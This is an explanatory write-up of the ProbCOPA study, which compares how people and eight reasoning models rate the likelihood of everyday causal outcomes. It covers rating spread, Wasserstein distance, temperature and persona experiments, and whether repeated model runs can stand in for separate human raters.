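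The raters were 328 native English speakers. They first rated five practice pairs and received feedback. One pair described a night of heavy rain and hypothesized that the sidewalk was still damp. A rater who gave it 11 had to move the slider to between 66 and 99 before continuing. A guide under the slider matched words to numbers, with 50 as a "totally even chance", 66 to 84 as "likely" and 100 as "absolutely certain". Kamath and colleagues excluded everyone who failed more than one of five hidden attention checks.

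The question differed slightly from the usual NLI question because raters judged how likely the hypothesis was to be an effect of the premise, not just how likely it was to be true. In one pair, the premise is that a girl looks pale and the hypothesis is that her father reads her a story. A rater who thought he might well have read to her anyway could still give a low rating. The ratings therefore aren't pure likelihoods, but this doesn't affect the comparison with people because the models answered the same question.

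### What people answered

Across all 210 pairs, the ratings clustered near 0, near 100 and around the middle, but a large share fell between these clusters. The ratings for each pair typically formed one peak, and a statistical test for extra peaks found none in any pair.

The ratings were also reproducible. Kamath and colleagues gave 30 of the pairs to 30 new people, whose average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages. The correlation was 0.97 for a third group, who read a question worded more like the models' prompt.

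People agreed closely on some pairs near the ends of the scale, but never on a rating near the middle. This is because of the pairs rather than the scale, since everyone would presumably give 50 to a fair coin landing heads, but ProbCOPA has no pair like that. People don't know how often a man who expects his team to win will bet on it, for example, so their estimates vary. They also tended to take somewhat longer on pairs with more varied ratings (a correlation of 0.31), which suggests that the ratings varied because the pairs were hard to judge, not because people clicked carelessly.

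### What the models answered

Kamath and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, all released in 2025: Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models received the same guide for converting words to numbers. Each model rated every pair 30 times, reasoning from scratch each time.

The models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. GPT-5 did so more than the others but still mostly avoided the very middle. When people were nearly sure that the hypothesis was true, or nearly sure that it wasn't, a model's median rating was close to theirs. For pairs in between, the models' medians diverged from people's. The second group of people had medians close to the first group's across the whole scale.

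The models' ratings also varied much less from run to run than people's ratings varied from person to person. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 pairs, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the same number all 30 times and hardly ever returned reasoning. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the service classified the questions as too easy to need reasoning, and they left the model out of the main results.

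The Wasserstein distance, used to compare whole sets of ratings, is the average number of points by which the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. If three people answer 60, 70 and 80 and a model answers 90 three times, the distance is (30 + 20 + 10)/3, or 20 points.

Kamath and colleagues found that the models' ratings were much further from the original raters' than the second group of people's were. Pooling the ratings of all eight models narrowed but did not close the gap. Single models were furthest from the original raters on pairs that people rated near the middle of the scale, while the distance between the two groups of people was about the same across the scale.

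A model can add to this distance by getting the typical rating wrong or by varying its ratings too little. In the example, a model that answered 70 every time would match people's median and still be 6.7 points away. People's ratings vary most on the middle pairs, so a model that always gave their median would be furthest from them there. The mismatch in medians is therefore better evidence than the distance that the models judge these pairs differently from people.

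### Attempts to widen the spread

Using 30 of the pairs, Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to bring the models closer to people.

Raising the temperature made the ratings more varied and brought some models closer to people. But before any model's ratings varied as much as people's, many of the answers turned into endless random text with no rating.

Each of the 30 runs also used a different persona, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa or a factory worker in Detroit nearing retirement. Another set of personas described personalities, such as someone imaginative who sometimes worries. Some models' ratings varied slightly more with personas, but none varied nearly as much as people's.

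For every model and all 30 pairs, the median rating with high reasoning effort was statistically indistinguishable from the median with low effort. Ni and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning rarely improved a model's predictions of how annotators would divide.

### Reasoning about what else could have happened

In a random sample of 100 of the models' chains of thought, Kamath and colleagues found that 90 considered other things that might have happened. In one pair, a bicycle tire is flat and the hypothesis is that its owner pumped air into it. Kimi K2 wrote that this was the most common response, but added that the owner might leave the tire flat, replace it or take the bike to a shop. For the pale girl, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that her father might instead give her medicine, ask what was wrong, take her to a doctor or let her rest.

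This approach seems sensible, and the instructions on people's practice screen were to do the same. Those instructions also included a note that some situations call for more uncertain answers, which the models' prompt lacked. The wording probably doesn't explain why the models avoided the middle, though, since the third group of people read a question closer to the models' and rated the pairs much as the others had. A more likely explanation is that a list of alternatives gives a reason to answer below 100 but doesn't determine how far below. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, the written reasoning may also not have produced the rating.

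Most models reasoned longer about pairs on which people's ratings were more scattered. The correlation between reasoning length and the spread of ratings was 0.50 for Gemini 3, 0.30 for GPT-5, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.14 for GLM-4.6. The length of GPT-5's reasoning was about as good a sign of disagreement among people as the time they took to answer.

### One peak or two

The single peaks differ from the pattern in the 2019 sliding-scale ratings, where about a fifth of the pairs had a sizeable second peak. Jiang and de Marneffe had suggested collecting ratings of this kind to separate slight disagreements about likelihood from different readings of a pair. The ProbCOPA ratings seem to reflect slight disagreements about likelihood, whereas *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that differing NLI labels often reflect different readings.

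Kamath and colleagues suggest that sharp divisions between people may not arise with the right data. This is plausible because a COPA premise describes one simple event and the hypothesis describes one possible result, which leaves little doubt about who or what the sentences refer to. A standard NLI pair can leave open whether its sentences refer to one prime minister or two. On this view, some of the disagreement on standard pairs comes from how they were written, and clearer pairs would remove it.

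However, the two studies also used different scales. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked how likely the hypothesis was, but one of their examples put the slider in the center for "The woman has brown hair", because a premise about a woman on a beach gives no information about her hair. The center meant "can't tell" on their scale, but it means an even chance in ProbCOPA. Someone rating the man at the microphone on the older scale could put the national anthem in the center, because the premise doesn't settle it, or near the bottom, because it is so unlikely. If raters split between these two readings, their ratings would form two peaks even if they agreed about the likelihood. The older study's three examples, at the far left, the far right and the center, may also help explain why hardly any of its ratings fell in between.

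The earlier raters had no practice with feedback, which would have taught them to use the scale in similar ways. The statistical tests differed too. The ProbCOPA test allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%, so it could have flagged about ten of the 210 pairs even if none had a second peak. It flagged none, which suggests that it tends to miss second peaks, particularly with fewer than 30 ratings per pair. Having people rate the 2019 pairs with the ProbCOPA slider, guide and practice session would show how much of the difference in results comes from the pairs.

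### Thirty runs are not thirty people

There is a more basic objection to comparing spreads. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, argue that asking a model the same question many times is "akin to repeatedly asking a question to the same participant". If so, the spread of the answers shows how sure the model is, not how much people differ. When they gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of answers from people in 19 populations.

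A medical methods paper, *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, makes the same comparison and concludes that treating 250 answers from one model as answers from 250 people makes confidence intervals too narrow, because the model's answers are strongly correlated.

Newer models also vary much less than people. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, had people and models rate pairs of tweets such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow" for formality and carefulness, from 0 to 100, and guess the writer's age. These are the average standard deviations of the answers for a single tweet:

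| | Formality | Carefulness | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The tweets on which a model's answers varied most were mostly not the ones on which people disagreed most. For the 12 models tested, the correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's ratings never exceeded 0.30. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that people used a slider while the models typed numbers, mostly multiples of five, so the answer format probably accounts for some of the differences in the shape of the ratings. The same caveat applies to ProbCOPA.

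Raising the temperature does little to vary a model's answers when the model is nearly certain. Suppose its raw score for one rating is 20 points above its score for any other. Under the exponential formula, each other rating would appear about twice in a billion answers at a temperature of 1 and about once in 22,000 at a temperature of 2. Brousse and Radpour (2026) found this pattern in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*. They asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences with "even" or "only", such as a claim that only Mike can bake a cake. For the "only" sentences, the model answered 5 every time, whereas people averaged 4.31. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's answers stayed highly stable at every temperature tested from 0 to 2.

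The objection weakens one of the ProbCOPA results. One person who rated the highway pair 30 times, forgetting each answer, might also give nearly the same number every time. Kamath and colleagues did not test this, so the narrow spread of a model's ratings doesn't show that it varies less than an individual person. It still shows that 30 runs are a poor substitute for 30 people, which matters to anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with models. The same applies to the three-way task, where Lee and colleagues sampled 500 labels per pair from one model.

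The pooled result also needs a different baseline. Kamath and colleagues compared the pool with a group of about 30 people, but it contains only eight judges if each model counts as one. By the usual square-root rule for sampling error, eight people would be roughly 1.5 times as far from the original raters as 30 people, so some of the gap that remained after pooling reflects the small number of judges. The models' errors probably also overlap, as they did on ChaosNLI, which would make the pool equivalent to fewer than eight people.

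The objection is weaker against the finding that models avoid the middle of the scale. A single model's misses on pairs with scattered ratings mean little, because any one person will often miss the crowd's median there too. But all eight models, each from a different company, missed in the same way, and the middle was one of the three places where people's ratings clustered.
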